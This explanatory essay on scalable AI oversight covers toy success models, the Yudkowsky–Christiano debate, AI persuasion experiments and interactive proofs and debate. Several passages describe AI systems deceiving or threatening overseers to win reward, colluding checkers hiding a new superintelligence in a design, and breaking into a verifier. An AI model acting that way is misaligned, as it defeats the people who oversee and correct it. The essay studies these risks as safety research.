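# AI oversight in the limit: fixed overseers versus overseers that grow with the systems they check

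## What is held fixed when AI capability is imagined to grow

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging what the system does and acting on that judgment. The overseer is the person, model or procedure that does this, and the overseen system is the AI it evaluates, trains or checks. During training, overseers label examples with the right answers or score the system's outputs, and a learning algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once the system is in use, overseers read its outputs, approve or refuse risky actions, and stop it when something goes wrong.

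The overseer may be a person, a person helped by AI tools, or an AI. In the simplest case, a person approves every action, but AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps on their own, act too often for that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives: people can approve actions only at set checkpoints, watch an agent as it runs, or review its work in batches, and AI tools can help them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button and override or reverse its output. Developers now also use internal models to automate safety evaluation and oversight, which makes it harder for them to tell whether and how their oversight works.

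Researchers call the effort to keep oversight working as AI improves "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight, which treats the overseer's time as the constraint. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, so the constraint became the overseer's ability.

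Let C be the capability of the overseen system and O the strength of the overseer, including everything that helps the overseer reach a correct verdict: skill, time, tools, and access to the system's inner workings. The capability-to-overseer ratio is C divided by O. Treating C and O as single numbers is a simplification. *Scalable AI control*, an undated Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says that AI does not move along a single spectrum of capability, and concludes that one can only ask whether a control method keeps working under a particular kind of progress.

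### The missing half of the claim

Christiano's essay also gives an example of oversight that gets worse as AI gets better. A user asks a learning system to do things and presses a button to reward it when it succeeds. This works well enough with a weak system. But a system that is a world-class party planner is rewarded for plans that look good to the user, whether or not the parties would be good, and it may learn to deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button.

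In this example, only the system improves. The user is not given a second planner to criticise the first one's plans, or a record of how earlier parties turned out. Christiano acknowledges that people who want to go on using the button must either accept worse results or keep doing extra work so that control "keeps up". The essay's wider analysis assumes no progress in reward engineering, which means designing the signal that a system learns from. Christiano calls that assumption implausible as a prediction but adopts it to find research problems.

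In the fixed-overseer limit, C grows without bound while O stays constant. This limit is legitimate to study, but the claim "oversight fails as AI improves" is incomplete without an account of what the overseer does in the meantime, and the fixed-overseer limit assumes that the overseer doesn't change.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating parts of AI research could narrow or widen the oversight gap, which it defines as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to spend more time on review and by speeding up the development of better oversight tools. AI agents also leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But automated research may produce results that people find hard to follow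 and far more output than they can read. Companies may also keep fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose their hands-on knowledge of the code. Researchers may also use the time that automation frees to make systems more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

An overseer can even become less effective without any change in the person. Bengio and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without looking. Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents, cited in the same report, are less discouraging. Experienced users approve automatically more often, but they also interrupt more often.

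So O may rise, stay constant or fall as C grows. A rule that relates the two, such as "O stays proportional to C", is a joint path.

### A toy success function

Suppose that oversight succeeds with probability

P = O / (O + C).

The formula is a toy model, meant only to rise with O, fall with C and stay between 0 and 1. Dividing top and bottom by O gives P = 1/(1 + C/O), so P depends only on the ratio of C to O. Elo ratings, chess scores whose differences predict who wins, use the same formula with strength on a logarithmic scale. This turns the ratio into a difference, the capability gap. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies this version of the formula to contests between overseers and AI systems.

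If a system has C = 1,000, an overseer with O = 1 succeeds with probability 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The probability rises to 50% with O = 1,000 and to about 99.9% with O = 1,000,000.

An iterated limit sends O and C to infinity one at a time, and the result depends on which goes first. If O is held fixed at any value, however large, while C grows, P falls to 0. Because this happens for every fixed O, raising O afterwards leaves the limit at 0, which means certain failure. If C is held fixed instead while O grows, P rises to 1. This happens for every fixed C, so raising C afterwards leaves the limit at 1, which means certain success.

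Neither order describes overseers and systems that improve together. Modeling that requires choosing C as a function of O and substituting it into the formula. If C = kO, where k is a constant, P stays at 1/(1 + k) however much both grow. If C = O², P equals 1/(1 + O), which goes to 0 as O grows.

| Rule for the overseer | P at C = 1,000 | P at C = 1,000,000 | Limit as C grows |
|---|---|---|---|
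| O stays at 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| O = C | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| O = C/9 | 10% | 10% | 1/10 |
| O = √C (the same as C = O²) | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| O = C² | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 1 |

The first two rows agree exactly at C = 1,000, so even a perfect measurement of how well today's overseers handle today's systems would fit both, though one leads to certain failure and the other to no change. Distinguishing them requires measurements at several levels of capability and some knowledge of how the overseer changed between those levels. In the row for O = √C, the overseer improves forever, but oversight still fails because the systems improve faster.

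A steady ratio does not guarantee adequate oversight either. In the row for O = C/9, the ratio stays constant and oversight fails nine times in ten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about differences. It defines a gap as AI capability minus control capability, which widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control capability. A widening gap may stay within an acceptable margin for some time, while a constant gap may already be too large. The paper adds that this algebra is not evidence that capability is outpacing control, which would have to be measured.

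In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes a joint path that people could measure. For each kind of risk, such as sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear), Canale models the effort developers need to hold a model of capability N to a fixed safety target as a constant a times N to the power α. The budget for this work grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, the effort takes a shrinking share of the budget; if α is above 1, the effort outgrows the budget. With the budget as O and the effort as C, the toy function goes to 1 in the first case, goes to 0 in the second, and stays at a constant in between when α is exactly 1. The outcome depends on how the two growth rates compare, so if the budget is instead proportional to N to the power β, the threshold for α is β.

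Canale reports that, in a reanalysis of public data on classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models, the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as N to the power 0.60, which is the favourable case. For sycophancy in another model family, the result was too uncertain to classify. The results cover particular risks, training methods and open models, and Canale makes no claim about which case holds for current frontier systems.

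### When the order of limits does not matter

The toy function gives two answers because an overseer strong enough for one system is too weak for a more capable one. To bring the chance of failure down to 1%, O must be 99 times C, which is 99,000 when C = 1,000 and 99 million when C = 1,000,000. *Uniform Convergence* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Los Angeles, traces the problem of swapping limits to this kind of dependence, where the larger one variable is, the larger the other must be before the function comes near its limit. One example in the notes, nx/(1 + nx), is the toy function with n for O and x for 1/C. For each fixed x it approaches 1 as n grows, but the worst-case error over all x remains 1 for every n. For oversight, this means that any overseer, however strong, would fail almost every time against some sufficiently capable system.

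The Moore-Osgood theorem gives a condition under which two limits can be taken in either order with the same result. *The Moore-Osgood Theorem on Exchanging Limits*, a teaching note from the University of New Mexico, explains that both inner limits must exist and that the function must approach one of them uniformly, meaning at a pace that does not depend on the other variable. Every joint path on which both variables grow without bound then gives that result too.

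For oversight, this amounts to a guarantee that an overseer of strength O fails with probability at most ε(O) against a system of any capability C, where ε(O) shrinks to 0 as O grows. The same bound must hold for every C. A separate bound for each C, which the toy function already has, is much weaker. If an overseer of strength O failed at most once in 2^O attempts against any system, for instance, strength 10 would keep failures below one in a thousand however fast C grew. Some real checking methods have guarantees of this form, including interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a prover of unlimited power.

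The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some functions have two limits that agree without it. This exception doesn't help with oversight if the probability of success only falls as C rises, because the limit of that probability as C grows is then also its worst case. Both orders can give certain success only if that worst case approaches certainty too, which is the uniform bound. Anyone who argues that oversight will hold up against systems of any capability, regardless of who improves faster, is committed to a bound of this kind.

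Oversight is easier if it only has to cover systems up to some maximum capability M. In the toy function, the probability of failure is then at most M/(O + M), and increasing the overseer's strength, O, can make this bound as small as desired. Without unlimited capability to consider, the remaining questions are practical: how strong the overseer must be, and whether it can reach that strength before systems reach M.

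### A ratio held fixed in statistics

Statisticians ran into the same difficulty with logistic regression, the standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease, depends on a set of variables. The classical theory holds the number of variables, p, fixed and lets the number of observations, n, go to infinity. In that limit the estimates are unbiased (they centre on the true values), and a formula gives their spread. Textbooks treat the theory as reasonably safe once n is five or ten times p.

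Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, let the number of variables p and the number of observations n both grow while keeping p/n constant, and the bias did not go away. In simulations with 4,000 observations and 800 variables, a ratio of 0.2, the estimates centred on about 1.5 times the true effects. In one such setting, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula. Tests that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 11% of the time.

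The most relevant test here kept the ratio of variables to observations (p/n) at 0.1 across three sizes. With 2,000 observations and 200 variables, the estimates were too large by a factor of 1.1703. Doubling both numbers gave 1.1687, and doubling them again gave 1.1681. These factors are approaching 1.1678, the value the new theory predicts for this ratio and signal strength, rather than 1, which would mean no bias. Earlier work had noticed biased estimates and attributed them to small samples, which implies that more data would remove the bias. Sur and Candès show that more data does not remove it if the number of variables grows in proportion, and that the classical result returns only as p/n goes to 0.

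Holding p fixed also hides a threshold. Above a certain value of p/n, which depends on the strength of the signal, the standard estimate almost surely does not exist, because some combination of the variables perfectly separates the yes cases from the no cases and the fitted coefficients grow without bound. When the variables have no effect, the threshold is p/n = 1/2. An analyst who fixes p and adds data never reaches it, because p/n falls toward 0. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) points out that penalizing the coefficients makes it possible to recover them from the same data, even where the standard estimate does not exist.

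In statistics, people became too confident because they held the difficulty of the problem fixed while letting the resources grow. The fixed-overseer limit holds the resources fixed while the difficulty grows, so if it misleads, it will tend to make people too pessimistic. The parallel is loose because the rows and columns of a data set can be counted, whereas C and O have no agreed units, and experiments would have to show whether their ratio determines success at all.

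The case against oversight therefore depends on three separate questions. The first is what follows if the overseer stays fixed, and whether it follows for every kind of overseer. The second is what follows along joint paths, where better training, help from AI or chains of overseers raise O as C rises. The third is which of these paths AI development is on.

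## The argument that a human overseer must fail

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, will kill everyone. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, publishes an edited version. The items that concern human judgment of an AI's behaviour fit together into one argument:

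1. Overseers train a system by rewarding the outputs that they judge to be good.
2. The reward records their judgment, which may be wrong. A system can earn it by doing the task well, or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. Human raters also make systematic errors, and a system that learns to predict their ratings learns those errors too.
3. A system that is more capable than its overseers considers options that they would not think of, and its outputs take effect in a world that they only partly understand. They cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.
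4. A system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead its overseers, even about how capable it is.
5. People are not secure. A sufficiently capable system can influence them by means that they would not understand even while watching.
6. The overseers remain people with ordinary human abilities, however capable the system becomes.
7. Beyond some level of capability, therefore, an overseer's approval is no longer evidence that an output is safe, and training on approval rewards outputs that fool the overseer.

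The sixth premise is that O stays fixed. Yudkowsky never states it separately, but he implies it in the wording of other items, such as the remark that people cannot foresee an output's consequences "using our own mental talent".

To show how people could fail to recognise a means of influence, Yudkowsky imagines giving the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. The design is correct and complete, but the reader cannot see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knows yet. Human minds, which are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis, may also have regularities that nobody has discovered.

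Without the sixth premise, the others describe weaknesses that every overseer has to some degree. An overseer's error only does harm if the system finds it. If a rater badly overrates one plan in a million, a system that considers ten plans will almost never find such a plan, but a system that searches a billion will find about a thousand. A rater must be more accurate to oversee a system that can search more plans, so the argument depends on how O compares with C.

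Yudkowsky also gives a reason to think that matching the system's intelligence would not be enough. He writes that nobody could guarantee that they fully understood the plans of an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them. In the toy function, equal strength also gives only an even chance of success.

The argument applies even if C stays finite, as long as C reaches the level where a failure kills everyone before O is high enough. Yudkowsky says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he claims they are not on course to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system at that level of capability.

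### AI checkers that might collude

Having AI systems check each other is the obvious way to raise O, but Yudkowsky argues that the checkers would not stay on the side of the people who use them. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, he expects that they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

In his example, an AI with a hidden goal of making paperclips checks the designs of another AI with a hidden goal of making staples. The designer does not know the checker's goal, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains by approving. In a simpler version, the designer hides code for a new superintelligence inside its design. A superhuman checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between designer and checker, but the people relying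 on the checker see nothing wrong.

If Yudkowsky is right, a checker that colludes adds nothing to O, however capable it is. O then stays near the human level even when there are many powerful checkers, because only help that people can trust counts toward it. This argument is more substantial than simply leaving AI assistance out, but it requires that the checker have goals that conflict with its users' goals and be able to recognise a deal that people cannot see. Yudkowsky says that human-level minds could not verify the commitment in his example. That leaves a range of capability in which AI checkers could be useful without being able to make such deals, and people might use checkers in that range to develop better oversight.

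### Sudden gains in capability

Yudkowsky also expects capability to rise quickly and to break many of the conditions for safety at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people for reproductive success, and their behaviour stayed roughly in line with it for tens of thousands of years, even after farming began. Then technology, including contraception, advanced far faster than selection, and what people wanted no longer matched what selection favoured.

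This claim is about how C and O change together. If C jumps while O responds slowly, O is nearly constant during the jump, so the fixed-overseer argument is a good approximation even though overseers improve in the long run. Suppose that O is 99 times C, so that the toy function gives a 99% chance of success. If C doubles ten times before the overseer can respond, the chance falls to about 9%. If the overseer instead restores its 99-fold lead after each doubling, the chance at any one check never falls below 98%. The overseer may eventually regain the same lead in the first case too, but that does not help if a single failure is fatal.

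The analogy with evolution only weakly supports a sudden jump. Natural selection could not detect a developing problem and change its methods, whereas developers can test a system during training, stop, and start again. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and answers that human evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. But it is still a single case, and selection had no foresight.

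### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose party-planner example showed how a reward button fails, answered Yudkowsky point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts the fixed-overseer conclusion almost completely, writing that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". He also agrees that if very powerful unaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) were already running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of staying in control.

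Yudkowsky holds that safety training done on weak systems must carry over to a dangerous system under drastically different conditions. Christiano answers that no foreseeable method of building AI requires such an abrupt change, because developers can keep training as capability gradually increases. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp capability gains is unjustified, and expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

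Christiano replaces the natural selection analogy with one about animal breeding. If people were being bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would probably remain friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. The breeders come from the population they are improving, so O rises along with C.

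Christiano, however, expects the change from AI that has a large impact on the world to AI that has transformed it beyond recognition to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. A reward function that improves in parallel would have to improve just as fast. He also thinks companies could sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to improve O at the same pace.

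Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how capable an overseer must be to check an AI's work. Yudkowsky holds that people could not verify a plan powerful enough to make the world safe, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be weaker than they are in that domain. Christiano doubts this because he thinks that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding it.

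If checking is k times easier than generating, the toy function becomes kO/(kO + C). With O fixed at 1,000 and k = 1,000, the overseer has an even chance against a system with C = 1,000,000, up from C = 1,000. But a constant advantage in checking only postpones the failure of a fixed overseer, because kO is still fixed. The advantage is more useful to an overseer who is also improving, since O can then lag well behind C without oversight failing.

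Experience in research is also better evidence about honest mistakes than about deception. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, and Kempe was not trying to hide it. Yudkowsky's argument supposes that an AI would design its work to get past a reviewer, which most engineers and scientists do not do. So Christiano's observation is good evidence that people can check the work of systems trying to help, and weaker evidence about systems trying to deceive them.

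Christiano doubts that the first powerful systems will be able to collude by reasoning about each other's code. He expects them to be so messy that, like people, they can understand one another only by watching behaviour. He adds that realistic oversight schemes do not depend on the checkers' incentives, because developers can use training to search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. For this to fail, AI systems would have to be inclined to cooperate, and training them to compete would also have to produce checks that do not work. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of moving between these two claims when the argument needs both.

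Someone still has to decide which objections are compelling, so the outcome depends on the overseer's judgment. Christiano had earlier proposed creating stronger judges by having many AI copies help people. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he acknowledged that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate.

The two agree about what happens to a fixed overseer facing an arbitrarily capable system. They disagree about how far C will rise before O can respond, whether AI help will count toward O, and how large a lead a system needs before people can no longer check its work. They also disagree about what people can learn before the first critical try. Both accept that this try has to succeed, but Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about how to make it succeed from experiments on weaker systems.

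### How easily AI persuades people

Yudkowsky's fifth premise, that people are not secure, can be partly tested. Christiano notes that Yudkowsky expects AI to be very good at manipulation by the time it can do anything decisive, which would make debates between AI systems in front of human judges pointless. Christiano thinks AI could just as well become superhuman at research first, because developers train systems mainly for research and many systems can work on it together.

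AI already persuades better than human experts in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

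| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

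The researchers then looked for ways to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' effect rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance. Limiting the AI to human speed and length worked much better. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

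O depends partly on the rules under which people receive information, so an organisation can remove much of an AI's advantage by capping the length and pace of the AI's case for its own work, without making the reviewers any smarter. The cap may also remove facts that the reviewers need. It worked on systems from late 2025 and early 2026, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work on more capable ones, which might make better use of 50 words.

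But an overseer who revises a verdict after learning relevant facts is doing the job well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories, facts and counterarguments accounted for most of the persuasive effect. A chatbot that supplied them without being instructed to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was instructed to. Only the version that had to argue without evidence differed credibly in its effect from the standard one.

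More worryingly, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research could not tell which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. A judge with this weakness rewards the side that makes more claims, which is close to what Yudkowsky's second premise predicts.

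The participants, however, were online survey-takers with no training in the subject and no responsibility for the outcome, and the task included no way to check claims. An auditor who can look things up, ask a colleague or postpone the decision has a higher O. The experiment provides only slight evidence of how much that helps. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

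Warning people about AI persuasion has had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which covers two experiments with 3,208 people, reports that such a warning gave some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. The difference in setting matters, because a warning that makes people discount accurate evidence about a conspiracy theory would make their judgment worse.

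Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

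Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over into the real world. This is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, because voters can ignore a chatbot, but a reviewer has to read what the system has written, often including its explanation of why the work is sound. Review therefore resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. The weak covert effect is more relevant to a separate worry, that AI assistants could gradually shift the opinions of staff who use them every day.

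The effect also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This helps a company that can reconsider a decision months later, but even one mistaken approval of an irreversible action can't be undone.

These experiments support a limited version of the premise that people are not secure. Current AI can change many people's minds within 15 minutes, and does so better than the best human persuaders available. But an average shift of about 13 points out of 100 is far from control over a person's judgment. A claim about the limit would also require knowing how the shift grows with C, which the experiments do not establish.

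### What economists know about smarter agents

Economists have long studied a similar relationship, in which a principal hires an agent who knows and does things the principal cannot see. The agent can use this advantage to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, and economists call the extra an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether a principal's losses become catastrophic as agents get smarter. He was responding to Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people lose control of society.

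Hanson argues that nothing in the economic literature predicts such an outcome. Agency problems get worse when more of the agent's actions are hidden, results are noisy, agents are hard to replace, or agents can coordinate. Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, which Hanson describes as infinitely smart, and the losses are typically modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom would be better off with less capable advisers.

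If this carries over to AI, the principal loses only a limited amount even if C is infinite and O is small. An example shows why the models give this result. A project is worth 100 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 90% if the agent works and 50% if it shirks. Working costs the agent 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds and cannot fine the agent for failure. A bonus of 25 for success makes working just worthwhile, because the extra 40% chance of earning it is worth 10. The principal then expects to receive 90 and pay 22.5, of which 12.5 is rent. A more intelligent agent faces the same choice, so the rent does not change.

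Now suppose a more intelligent agent discovers how to fake success at no cost, and the fake does damage D. The agent nets 12.5 on average by working and 25 by faking, so it fakes. The principal pays the bonus and suffers the damage, and nothing in the contract limits D. The agent's greater intelligence gave it an action that the principal had not considered when writing the contract, rather than making it better at choosing between known actions.

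Standard principal-agent models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that a court will enforce the contract. Models with a principal who reasons less well than the agent are rare. In the few that include actions unknown to the principal, the results tend to follow directly from the modeller's assumptions about those actions. The literature therefore supports Hanson where capability means choosing well from a known list of actions, but it offers little evidence either way where capability adds actions to the list, which is Yudkowsky's third premise.

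Hanson's argument also depends heavily on the phrase "all else equal." Yudkowsky expects more capable systems to hide more of what they do and to coordinate more easily, and both are on Hanson's list of things that make agency harder. The child ruler is also less helpless than the example suggests, because courts, relatives and rival advisers watch each adviser. These watchers are adults of similar ability to the adviser, so the ruler's effective O is much higher than a child's. With AI agents, the principal would need equally capable watchers who do not collude, or a method of checking that catches harmful actions that nobody thought of beforehand.

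## Fixed checkers that hold against provers of any strength

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed methods that let a weak party check a strong party's work without trusting that party or redoing the work. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks partly random questions before accepting or rejecting it. The verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover (completeness) and, with high probability, reject a false claim from any prover (soundness). Soundness covers every message a prover could send, including tricks nobody anticipated, whereas the contracts in standard economic models cover only actions the principal knows about.

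Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gives the example of a business that has more transactions than it can process and sends them to a cloud company. The business wants a guarantee that the answers are right even if the cloud operator is dishonest. In Thaler's tests, producing an answer with such a guarantee took less than ten times as long as producing it without one.

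### How the sumcheck protocol catches a lie

Many interactive proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. The prover claims to know the total of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to zero or one. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are too many for any computer to add up. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, which wrap around like the hours on a clock.

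Take the polynomial f(x, y) = x + xy, modulo 101. Its values at the four combinations of zeros and ones are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true total is 3. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial in x alone, which should be f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). An honest prover sends 3x. The verifier checks that the polynomial's degree is no higher than it should be, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total.
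2. The verifier picks a random number from the field and fixes x at that number. The prover now has to defend the value that its polynomial takes there.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in y, which should be f with x fixed. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the value under dispute, and picks a random number for y.
4. The verifier calculates f once, at the two random numbers, and compares the result with the prover's.

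Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 4. To pass the first check, it sends 4x, which agrees with the true polynomial, 3x, only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 10, the prover's polynomial gives 40, but the true value is 30. The prover then sends 10 + 20y, which passes the next check because 10 + 30 = 40, but the true polynomial is 10 + 10y. If the verifier picks y = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The verifier calculates f(10, 7) = 80 and rejects the claim.

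A lying prover escapes only if one of the random numbers falls where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance of escape in any round is at most d divided by the size of the field. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) adds up these chances over all the rounds:

probability of accepting a false total ≤ (number of variables × degree) / (size of the field).

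*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the degree here can be the highest degree in any single variable, which gives a tighter bound than the total degree does. In the small example, the bound is 2 × 1/101, or about 2%.

With 20 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ elements, the bound is 60 divided by 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A prover that made a million fresh attempts every second would need at least 1,200 years, on average, to succeed once. The verifier receives at most 80 numbers and evaluates the polynomial once, while computing the sum directly would take more than a million evaluations.

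The prover's capability does not appear in the formula. Even an infinitely intelligent prover has to send each polynomial before it learns the random number that will test it. The verifier can make the bound arbitrarily small by using a larger field, and the same bound then applies to every C. This uniformity lets O and C go to infinity in either order. The proof assumes that the verifier does its arithmetic correctly and that nobody can predict its random numbers. A system that breaks into the verifier's computer can violate these assumptions and defeat the verifier, even though the proof is correct.

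### What a weak verifier can check

Many problems can be turned into sums of polynomials. In a logical formula, for example, 1 can stand for true and 0 for false. The product xy then stands for "x and y", and 1 − x for "not x". Adding up the polynomial's values over every assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables counts the ways of making the formula true.

Building on this idea, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check in polynomial time by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One such problem is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves under perfect play. A verifier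 far too weak to analyse the game can therefore check the answer of a prover that has analysed it completely. The theorem also implies that no prover, however capable, can help this kind of verifier check problems outside PSPACE.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that these methods apply only to tasks with precise mathematical definitions. Training an AI to draft fair contracts, for example, relies on human judgment of what is fair. Researchers model this judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. IP = PSPACE no longer holds when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Sumcheck helps show why, because its last step evaluates the polynomial at numbers like 10 and 7, not just at 0 and 1. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but nobody has a formula for that person's judgment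 into which the verifier could put a 10.

### Adding a second prover

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that works even when the judge is a black box. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trying to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

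One of their examples is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge settles a question about more than 10³⁰ numbers with some addition and one primality test.

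Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play on both sides and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who could only check a single proposed answer would be limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", because no real system plays optimally. They also say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that experiments must show where this is true.

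In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its result and its two inputs. This comes to about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps and about 63 bits for one of 10¹⁸ steps.

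This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. In practice, the judge can stay the same while the debaters improve, but the honest debater has to keep up with the dishonest one. If the honest debater counts as part of the overseer, O rises along with C. Debate therefore replaces the gap between the judge and the AI with a gap between two AIs. This second gap is easier to keep small, but debate gives no protection if both AIs are dishonest. Experiments are needed to measure how well real judges do with debates between language models.

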